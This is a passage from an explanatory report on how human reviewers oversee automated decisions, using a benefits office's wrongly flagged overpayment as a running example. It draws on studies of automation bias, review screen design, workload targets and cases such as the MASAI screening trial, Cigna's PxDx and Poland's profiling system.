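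The remedy is to review a random sample of the flags outside the main queue. Setting aside 300 of the office's 2,600 monthly reviews for this would use 75 hours and leave 7,700 flags to sample from. Suppose nine of the 300 sampled flags, or 3%, are wrong. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.4% to 5.6%, a range that includes the 3.9% break-even point, so the office would need to combine several months of samples before moving its threshold. It should also compare rates across scores and types of claim, since an average of 3% could hide a group with a rate of 20%.

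These checks have to be more thorough than ordinary reviews. If reviewers catch only half of the wrong flags and find nine, there are probably about 18. Calling the employer in every sampled case would give a much better estimate. The sample also has to be random. If staff pick files that look interesting, or reviewers skip the tedious ones, the result is a poor guide to the rest.

### Rare errors and too many alerts

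People miss more of what they rarely see, so a reviewer's catch rate isn't fixed, although the routing rule treats it as if it were. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. This increase in misses is called the *prevalence effect*. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they say yes.

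Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses. Other researchers found that the effect largely disappeared in a simple search when volunteers could correct their last answer. Wolfe's group still found it in harder searches, and later among breast radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of cancers added to their normal work, but 12% in a test session where half of the cases had cancer. The size of the effect may differ for a caseworker, who compares wage entries rather than searching a picture, but there is little reason to assume that caseworkers catch the same share of errors as errors become rare.

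Routing can help by raising the share of errors in the queue. In the office's example, the share rises from 10% to 30%, so a reviewer sees a wrong flag every three or four files instead of every ten. But if reviewers receive the random sample as a separate pile marked "low risk", they may expect to find no errors. Mixing the sampled files into the main queue without a label avoids this.

Hospitals have a related problem with software that warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. According to a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of these alerts. Many dismissals are right because the warning didn't matter for that patient, but a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless alerts may also dismiss an important one. In a 2017 study of American primary care, Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder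 with each additional one they received during a patient's visit.

Adding flags to the queue can therefore make reviewers miss more errors in the other files. Suppose a cautious manager adds 1,000 files, 5% of them with errors, to the riskiest 2,600 without adding staff. Time per file falls from 15 minutes to about 11. If the catch rate drops from 50% to 45%, reviewers catch 351 of the original 780 errors and 22 or 23 of the 50 new ones. The total falls from 390 to about 373, even though the office reviews more files.

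### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The Swedish trial MASAI was a large randomised test of routing in breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every scan. MASAI compared this with a procedure in which AI decided how many radiologists would read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 105,915 women screened between April 2021 and December 2022.

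The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. Readers could see the score from the start. For scans scored 8 or above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and readers were supposed to display these marks only after looking at the images without them. Radiologists made every final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

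| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings than under the usual procedure. They needed about 181 readings per cancer found, down from 419. False alarms hardly increased.

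Screening that finds more cancers could still miss dangerous ones. The final analysis therefore counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the new procedure was no more than 20% worse, the margin set in advance. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

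The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from routing, because radiologists in the AI group also had scores and marks, and no group received only one kind of help. Hernström and colleagues designed the scores partly to take advantage of the prevalence effect. They wanted readers to expect more cancer in high-risk scans and so miss less of it, and to expect little in low-risk scans and so raise fewer false alarms. Radiologists still recalled only 38.9% of the women with the very highest scores, though they were supposed to recall all of them unless the finding was obviously false.

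Every scan in MASAI still had at least one reader, so the trial offers a benefits office some evidence about where to add a second reviewer but much less about which flags it could leave unread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined past scans with the version of the software used in MASAI and with a newer one. In both versions, only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. More than half would therefore have gone to a single reader, although some had probably not been visible on the scan. Of the cancers that screening did find, the share with the top score rose from 87.1% in the older version to 93.5% in the newer one. A software update can change who gets a second reading even if nobody changes the threshold, so the office should repeat its random sample after each update.

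### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

In MASAI, radiologists had AI information for nearly every scan. The radiology experiment mentioned earlier suggests that it can be better to give each case to either the radiologist or the AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without clinical history, and with and without AI predictions, and measured their accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Clinical history improved average accuracy, but AI predictions didn't.

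The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions made radiologists more accurate when it was highly confident but less accurate when it was uncertain.

The researchers used the results to calculate who should read each X-ray for airspace opacity, a cloudiness in the lungs, depending on the AI's prediction. They counted radiologists' time at $10 a patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss cost enough, people should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without seeing the AI's prediction. The most accurate division made fewer costly mistakes than unassisted radiologists and saved $4.90 of their time per patient. These findings were calculated from experimental data, and nobody ran a clinic this way. They also depend on using a specific AI with a 2019 design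 and allowing it to decide alone.

In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested such a division on new participants. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's assessment. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI 73.3%. But people were more accurate than the AI on statements it gave a 33% to 69% chance of being true, and less accurate on the rest. The researchers predicted that giving people only the statements the AI was uncertain about would raise accuracy to 75.1%, or to 74.8% if people didn't see the AI's assessment. In the second stage, the results for all five arrangements came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions.

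The gain over the AI alone is modest, and a better AI may remove it. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of statements would still send people a substantial but much smaller share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The participants were members of the public with a search engine, so the estimate may not apply to caseworkers who can phone an employer.

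MASAI compared AI-supported reading with two unaided radiologists and never tested the AI by itself, so it doesn't contradict the X-ray experiment or show that sharing cases works better than dividing them. Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025) describes a 2025 editorial in which Topol and Rajpurkar, who also worked on the X-ray experiment, called for clearly separate roles for radiologists and AI. For the benefits office, dividing cases is easiest to defend if the system acts alone only when it decides in the claimant's favour, as New Zealand's accident insurer planned.

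### When a second reviewer helps

MASAI gave the riskiest scans a second reader, and the office could do the same with flags. If two reviewers each miss half of the wrong flags and their misses are independent, both miss only a quarter. What happens to right flags depends on who can cancel. For the riskiest 2,600 flags, with 780 wrong ones among them:

| Arrangement | Wrong flags caught | Right flags wrongly cancelled |
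|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 390 | 91 |
| Two reviewers, either can cancel | 585 | 177 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to cancel | 195 | 5 |

The last arrangement catches fewer errors than one reviewer would, though an office might think it more careful. It makes sense only if a false override is more dangerous than a missed error. The office can also have the two reviewers discuss the flags they disagree on, as the Swedish radiologists discussed difficult scans in a consensus meeting.

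After one reviewer has let a flag from the risky group stand, it still has an 18% chance of being wrong, compared with 3% for an unreviewed flag outside the group. If the second review is independent of the first, reviewing the risky flag again would be worth far more than reviewing one outside the group for the first time.

But reviewers' misses are often not independent. In the earlier example, a reviewer who only read files could catch 240 of 1,000 wrong flags, 80% of the 300 caused by double filings and none of the others. A second such reader would raise the total to at most 288, because neither can see from the file that income was compensation. If misses were independent across all wrong flags, the total would be 422. If the second reviewer also rings the employer, the two could catch up to 638.

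Two reviewers may also miss the same error because they see the same output, with highlighting that draws both of them away from the mistake. Automation bias affects teams too, so adding another reviewer doesn't remove it. The second reviewer should at least make their decision before seeing the first one's.

The same problem arises when the system counts as one of the two judges. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A caseworker who thinks the wages look too high can make this mistake by taking the system's agreement as confirmation when both are relying on the same duplicated entry.

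There are ways to make the judgements more independent. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This procedure did better than two radiologists alone. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training AI to focus on information people aren't already using. A benefits office could, for example, have software search every file for duplicate wage entries while caseworkers spend their time on the telephone.

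## Designing what the reviewer sees and when

Once the wrongly flagged woman's file has been routed to a caseworker, the design of the screen affects whether the caseworker notices the second wage entry. The office could have the screen first show the flag, the sum to repay and a button marked "confirm", or it could have the screen show her wage records first and hide the system's conclusion until the caseworker has looked at them.

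### Judging the case before seeing the output

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call *anchoring*. In an experiment from the 1970s, Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune in front of volunteers, then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This happened even though the volunteers could see that the wheel had nothing to do with the question, and a caseworker has much better reason to take a proposed repayment seriously.

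In a 2024 study, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues planted wrong advice in simulated court cases and showed it to participants either before or after they gave their own verdict. The wrong advice reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before. Wrong advice can mislead professionals too. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they were told came from an AI. The least experienced classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

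But reviewers can also anchor on their own initial judgement. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues, some of the 19 veterinary radiologists had to record a provisional reading before they could see the AI's. They agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, and found it less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Judging first can therefore raise the false override rate as well as the catch rate, so a benefits office would have to measure both.

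Fogliato and colleagues were surprised to find that recording a provisional reading didn't make the task take longer. But a caseworker who has to add up wages before seeing the system's total might well need more time. If this added three minutes to a 15-minute review, the office's five reviewers could handle about 2,170 flags a month instead of 2,600. If 30% of those flags were wrong, as before, the reviewers would have to catch 60% of the errors instead of 50% to correct the same 390. A slightly smaller improvement would be enough if the office dropped the least risky files from the queue.

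It is also hard to hide the system's output, because the caseworker knows that the system flagged every file in the queue. The screen can hide only the score, the sum and the reason. The office could mix in some claims that the system didn't flag, so that being in the queue no longer reveals the system's answer, but caseworkers would have to read those claims too.

Newer evidence from industry supports this, though it comes from a company describing its own product. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on the Duolingo English Test in which human review could amplify false signals from an AI, but changing how reviewers interacted with the AI could restore their independent judgement.

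### Explanations that expose errors and explanations that persuade

An explanation should help a caseworker tell right flags from wrong ones, but it can instead make every flag more convincing. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, people classified product reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was correct.

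The type of explanation shown to reviewers may affect how often they follow wrong advice. In a pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time when it came without an explanation. The rate was almost the same (62.5%) when the explanation was based on the features of the case, but rose to 70.9% when the explanation predicted how the decision would turn out. Participants varied so much that the difference is only suggestive.

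Explanations reduce reliance on wrong outputs when they make the mistake easy to see. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. In a small exploratory study, they gave explanations designed to make the AI's errors as obvious as possible to 15 people, who followed wrong answers less often than people whose explanations made the errors less obvious. The researchers concluded that people don't follow an AI they know to be wrong. An explanation therefore helps most when checking it takes less work than solving the problem from scratch.

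Language models often write fluent rationales that give the reader nothing to check. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested such rationales in a real competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries should go to the next round. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, recommended passing or failing each entry. Each evaluator was randomly assigned two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with a written rationale.

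Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, they followed the recommendation 12 points more often when it came with a rationale. On objective criteria, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts responded the same way as the others. Lane and colleagues point out that the model generates the text of its rationale the same way it generates its recommendation, so the rationale is a plausible justification for the answer, not a record of how the model reached it.

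The added deference did not improve the quality of decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper based on 3,002 of these decisions, both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening, but rationales added nothing to bare recommendations. In a later version, which Wright (2026) describes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only bare recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who read the rationales rejected more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person recognises bad advice and rejects it. The two versions disagree about whether evaluators with rationales did better than evaluators without AI, but in both, adding a rationale did not improve on the recommendation alone.

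Another 2026 experiment, whose abstract appears on Science to Startup, also found that written narratives made people rely more on both right and wrong predictions without meaningfully improving accuracy. The more persuasive narratives may even have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. An office shouldn't choose explanations by how well they read, because language models already produce explanations that score highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility, as Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Quality Without Usefulness*.

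For the woman with the double filing, a rationale might read, "The claimant's earnings rose to €2,800 in March, which exceeds the limit for her household." This sentence matches the data and leads the caseworker away from the mistake. A better explanation would list the two wage entries behind the total, with their dates and the employer's name. The finding on objective criteria suggests a rationale may do little harm when the dispute is about a wage figure. The risk is greater when the caseworker has to judge something less clear-cut, such as whether the claimant had a reasonable excuse for reporting her income late.

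### Confidence scores

A confidence score takes little time to read, and it can help people decide when to rely on a system. In 2020 Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was high and less when it was low, but their decisions didn't become more accurate overall. The researchers thought any gain in accuracy might depend on whether people have information that the AI lacks.

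Later work shows how a score can do harm. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people hurried over statements that the AI rated as certainly true. If a double filing produces a score of 0.97, the caseworker is likely to hurry through a file that needs attention. Still, radiologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers when they could see the AI's scores, though the trial couldn't isolate the scores' effect.

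The benefits office can use its score for routing and leave it off the screen. A caseworker who sees a score of 0.83 still has to find out whether the wages are right. If the office does show scores, it should first check that they are accurate for each type of case.

### Pauses, questions and reasons

Designers can also slow the reviewer down on purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of doing this in 2021, with 199 people who chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to wait before the AI's suggestion appeared, others had to request it, and others had to make their own choice first. These participants still followed some wrong suggestions, but less often than people who got the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

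Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an office that chooses a design by satisfaction survey might end up with the one that helps reviewers catch the fewest errors. Caseworkers have to use their office's software, but those who dislike a screen may click through it or take a break during the forced wait. The designs also helped participants who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't.

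Pauses annoy reviewers less when they are used only for selected cases. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) gave people more time when the AI's confidence was low, which weakened anchoring in cases where the AI was unsure and wrong. Basing pauses on low confidence wouldn't help the wrongly flagged woman if her duplicate entry made the system more confident. The office would do better to tie the pause to a feature of the case, such as two equal payments within a week.

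Asking reviewers a question gives them something to do with the extra time. In a 2023 experiment, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements were logically sound. Participants recognised flawed reasoning more often when an AI framed its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong or gave no help. A benefits system could similarly show a caseworker the question "Are these two wage entries separate payments?", which directs attention to specific evidence in a way that a box marked "I have reviewed this case" does not.

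Having to justify a decision can also help. In a follow-up to Skitka's flight-simulation experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer automation errors than students who weren't accountable for either. But a reviewer can give reasons without checking anything. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described continuing to prompt an AI and approve its actions without thinking about the content, sometimes without noticing. The researchers concluded that the amount of interaction isn't by itself evidence of effective oversight.

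### The personnel-selection experiment

A simpler approach is to warn reviewers. In 2023 Kupfer and colleagues had people preselect job applicants using a dashboard with AI recommendations. Before they started, one group read general information, another read that the system could make errors, and a third read that they were responsible for the decision. The researchers also varied how much the dashboard condensed the applicants' data.

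People who had read about system errors checked the recommendations more thoroughly than those who had read only general information. To the researchers' surprise, people who had read about their responsibility did not check more thoroughly. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants, though this correlation doesn't prove that the warning improved anyone's choices. The researchers advised organisations to inform people about possible errors and to show them data in a less condensed form.

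This finding seems to conflict with the accountability experiment, but the students there were answerable for a specific result, while Kupfer's participants had only read a statement. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review and the hiring and lending experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues also found that warnings worked poorly. With a specific warning, such as "this system sometimes counts one month's wages twice", the caseworker at least knows where to look, but none of these studies compared specific warnings with general ones.

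### The UK Home Office's immigration tool

Reviewers may favour whichever answer takes less effort to give. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which action officials should consider next in a migrant's case. According to *Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, documents obtained through freedom-of-information requests show that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Training materials mention recommendations about deportation and immigration bail conditions.

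The Home Office replied that the tool, IPIC, makes no decisions. In a passage quoted by the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, it describes IPIC as a set of business rules that provides "recommendations only". A member of staff considers each recommendation and can accept or reject it, and the Home Office sets no targets for either. The lack of targets addresses the worry that managers demand a certain number of acceptances, but not the extra work of rejecting a recommendation.

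In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, used in decisions about GPS ankle tags. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to "design nudges" that encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports that the regulator is investigating. Privacy International quotes lawyers for affected people who say officials sometimes accept a recommendation without recording any reason. That fits the reported design, but nobody has published a comparison of acceptance rates with and without the explanation requirement, so the requirement's effect is unknown.

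A simple calculation shows how such a requirement could matter. Suppose a benefits caseworker thinks there is a probability *q* that a flag is wrong, and getting the answer right is worth ten minutes of effort to them. Writing a reason takes four minutes. The table shows how sure the caseworker must be that the flag is wrong before cancelling it becomes the more attractive choice:

| When the caseworker must write a reason | Cancels the flag if *q* is above |
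|---|---|
| Only for cancelling it | 70% |
| For either answer | 50% |
| Only for letting it stand | 30% |

In the first row, cancelling is worth 10*q* − 4 and letting the flag stand is worth 10(1 − *q*). The two are equal when *q* is 70%, so a caseworker who is 60% sure that the woman owes nothing would still let her payment stop. If the caseworker has to give reasons for either choice, the four minutes count against both and no longer affect the decision.

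The office may want caseworkers to cancel flags even more readily. If wrongly stopping a payment does five times the harm of letting an overpayment continue, they should cancel whenever *q* is above about 17%. This could justify requiring a reason only for stopping a payment, which also gives the claimant something to challenge. But a tired caseworker could then clear the queue by cancelling flags. Requiring a reason for either decision removes that shortcut, but the office then has to tell its caseworkers that the two mistakes aren't equally serious.

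Keeping reasons short would limit the time reviewers spend writing them. The office's reviewers let 2,119 of the riskiest 2,600 flags stand. Spending one minute explaining each of those 2,119 decisions would take about 35 hours a month, or 5% of their time.

### What people doing the checking want

A screen that helps reviewers catch errors in a one-hour experiment may still wear them down over months. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues held workshops with twelve people from psychology and computer science, who tried out the job of overseer but didn't do it professionally. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades.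 They also wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a chance to contribute meaningfully and contact with other overseers.

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who did oversight work as part of their jobs. For three months, the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. They also lacked a shared standard. One tutor noticed having treated the same thing as a problem in one conversation and as the opposite in another.

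After two months, the researchers added five features to the interface and used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions. Seven of the eight tutors valued a filter that let them choose conversations, and many liked being able to share interesting ones with colleagues. The tutors still doubted that their feedback mattered, and Faas and colleagues argue that interface design can't solve this if the organisation doesn't use the feedback. The tutors reviewed conversations after students had seen them, and the study measured the tutors' experience of the work, not how many errors they caught. A filter could make checking worse if reviewers use it to avoid dull files, so the benefits office could let caseworkers choose the order of their files but not which ones they review.

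### A screen for one overpayment flag

The office can now redesign the screen for the woman's file. Nobody has tested these elements together, and several of the findings come from studies of people doing quite different tasks.

| Step | What the caseworker sees or does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | Dated wage entries, the claimant's reply and the employer's telephone number, with no score or repayment sum | Wrong advice did more damage when Agudo and colleagues showed it before participants had judged the case |
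| First judgement | Enters the month's wages and marks any income that the rules disregard | Radiologists who recorded a reading first agreed with the AI less, in the study by Fogliato and colleagues |
| A known weakness | For two similar entries, a notice that the system can count wages twice | People whom Kupfer and colleagues told about system errors checked more |
| A question | "Are these separate payments? Which record shows this?" | Questions worked better than explanations in the experiment by Danry and colleagues |
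| The system's answer | Its sum next to the caseworker's, with the entries it used and no written rationale | Rationales increased deference without improving decisions, as Lane and colleagues found |
| Decision | Lets the flag stand, cancels it or changes the sum, with a short reason for any answer and no option selected in advance | Privacy International reports that Home Office officials must explain only rejections |
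| Afterwards | Learns what happened to the case and whether the office fixed the cause of the error | The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed couldn't see whether their work mattered |

Entering the wages first isn't enough, because a caseworker who just adds up the entries will get €2,800, the same wrong total as the system. The question about separate payments gives them a reason to check the dates and ring the employer. If the employer confirms that it filed the same €1,400 twice, the caseworker can cancel the flag and enter "duplicate filing" as the reason.

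## Giving reviewers time, authority and skill

The redesigned screen prompts the caseworker to ring the employer about the two wage entries. Whether the caseworker calls depends on things the screen's design can't change, such as how many other files are due that day and how managers treated the last person who cancelled a flag by mistake.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that reviewers can reduce a system's risks only if they meet four conditions. Reviewers need *causal power*, the ability to change the result, which a broken stop button doesn't give them. They need *epistemic access*, which is enough knowledge of the case and the system to see that something is wrong and how to fix it. They also need *self-control*, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. Finally, they need *fitting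 intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

All four depend heavily on decisions that managers make:

| Condition | What the office has to decide | How the wrongly flagged woman loses her payment without it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Who may cancel a flag without asking a supervisor | The caseworker finds the double filing but can only add a comment |
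| Epistemic access | Which records reviewers can open and whom they may ring | The caseworker sees total wages of €2,800 and no dates |
| Self-control | How many files a day, how long a shift, how much variety | The caseworker reaches her file at the end of the day and clicks through it |
| Fitting intentions | What managers count and reward | The caseworker suspects a mistake but is one stopped payment short of a target |

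Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a reviewer meet the four conditions, rather than as a fifth condition. They based the conditions on legal and philosophical analysis and earlier psychology, not on an experiment, and they leave open how much of each is enough. An office can't use the list to predict its catch rate, but can use it to help explain a low one.

### How long a signature takes

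In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software, called PxDx, compared the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for. When they didn't match, the claim went to a doctor to sign. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims took about ten seconds.

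At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 rejections take about 100 hours. At the benefits office's 15 minutes a file, they would take 75,000.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, matches codes without using AI, and runs after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. That addresses the concern that software kept patients from being treated, though a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill. In that response, Cigna didn't explain what the doctor's signature added. If a clinic entered the wrong diagnosis code, a doctor could discover this only by opening the file. The reported figures came from internal company documents and measure speed, so they don't show how many rejections were wrong.

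A benefits office can produce a milder version of this with a productivity target. Suppose each caseworker has six and a half hours a day for reviews, reading a file takes ten minutes, and calling an employer takes another 20. With a target of 26 files a day, the caseworker has time for six calls. If a manager raises the target to 36, reading takes six hours and leaves time for one call. The caseworker gets through 38% more files but gives up nearly all the calls, which were the only way to discover that someone's income was compensation.

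The Dutch data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned about such targets in a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). The draft sets no minimum time for a review, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it suggests that organisations ask whether reviewers must complete a set number of cases a day.

Targets can also change what reviewers are trying to do. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) uses Australia's Robodebt scheme as its example. Staff were formally responsible for checking the automated debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because managers' targets rewarded volume over accuracy. According to the report, these employees had the power and understanding to override the system, at least in theory, but their intentions, shaped by the targets, were unsuited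 to oversight.

### Overruling the system in Poland and Austria

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, using data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined what help they could get. The labour ministry had presented the software as advisory, and advisers had the authority to change a person's category. But official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, showed that advisers changed fewer than one classification in 100.

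Advisers changed fewer than one in 100 of the software's classifications. This could mean that the software was nearly always right, but if one classification in ten was wrong, advisers corrected less than a tenth of the errors. The EDPS gives reasons to suspect that they missed many. Advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the software, and its output was hard to assess. They had the right to overrule it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

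Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the government needed a statute, not just a regulation, to set out which data the profiling used, and the government abolished the system the following year. The ruling wasn't based on whether advisers could exercise their authority.

Austria's employment service planned a similar system, which predicted people's chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. It wanted to concentrate its more expensive help on the middle group. Ben Green recounts in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that the service praised the system as objective and precise, but called it just a "second opinion" that a person would review when critics pointed out its limitations. An adviser who hears both messages has little idea how readily to disagree with the system.

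The Austrian data-protection authority blocked the system in August 2020, before its planned nationwide launch. It doubted that internal instructions alone would stop advisers from routinely adopting the system's results. The employment service said its advisers would make the decisions, and a court overturned the ban that December. Three years later, Austria's highest administrative court sent the case back for another decision. Because the dispute began before the launch, there is no data on how often advisers would override the system in normal nationwide use, and the case is evidence of a foreseeable risk rather than of errors that advisers missed.

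### Blame for overriding and blame for not overriding

Reviewers may expect more blame for wrongly cancelling a flag than for wrongly confirming it, because cancelling is a visible personal choice, while confirming follows the system's recommendation and the mistake may never be discovered. Suppose a caseworker expects nine times as much blame for a wrong cancellation as for a wrong confirmation. To minimize expected blame, the caseworker should cancel only when at least 90% sure that the flag is wrong. The right threshold was about 17% in the earlier calculation, which weighted the two mistakes five to one.

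Making reviewers accountable can improve or worsen their supervision. Sterz and colleagues expect people to pay more attention if they have to justify their conduct, but warn that reviewers may let an output stand if overriding it means filing a report and they can't think of a good explanation. A sense that something looks odd may be a good reason to ring an employer, even though it is a poor explanation to put in a report. The Dutch draft also warns that reviewers may be reluctant to challenge an algorithm in a strict hierarchy, or where managers punish mistakes harshly.

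An office could reduce this imbalance by checking confirmations as often as cancellations and by judging both on what the reviewer could have known. It could also let a caseworker pause a flag for a week without having to claim that the system made an error.

When nobody catches an error, the reviewer is easy to blame. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial-recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the police investigation, which the chief called "sloppy", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he argues that the chief and the vendors bore more responsibility because they chose to use the system. In a 2024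 settlement, the department agreed not to arrest people based solely on facial-recognition results.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The EDPS reports that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that federal investigators also criticised Uber's design for doing too little to ensure that she watched the road. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had some control over where she looked, but Uber had given her the kind of long, uneventful monitoring task that Bainbridge had warned about 35 years before the crash.

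The four conditions help to judge such cases. According to Sterz and colleagues, people are morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had enough causal power, epistemic access and self-control to do so. A caseworker who couldn't see the wage dates isn't to blame for missing the double filing, even if they signed the decision. Several people can meet these conditions at once, so one reviewer's carelessness doesn't excuse the manager who set the target. Without such a test, a reviewer can become what Elish called a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over, like the captain of the USS John McCain.

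### Keeping the skill to disagree

Reviewers can lose skill even when they have enough time and authority. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI for some patients.

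| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

After AI was introduced, doctors working without it found adenomas in about six fewer patients per 100 than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Bainbridge's argument that unused skills deteriorate would predict this drop, which seems to have happened within months to doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

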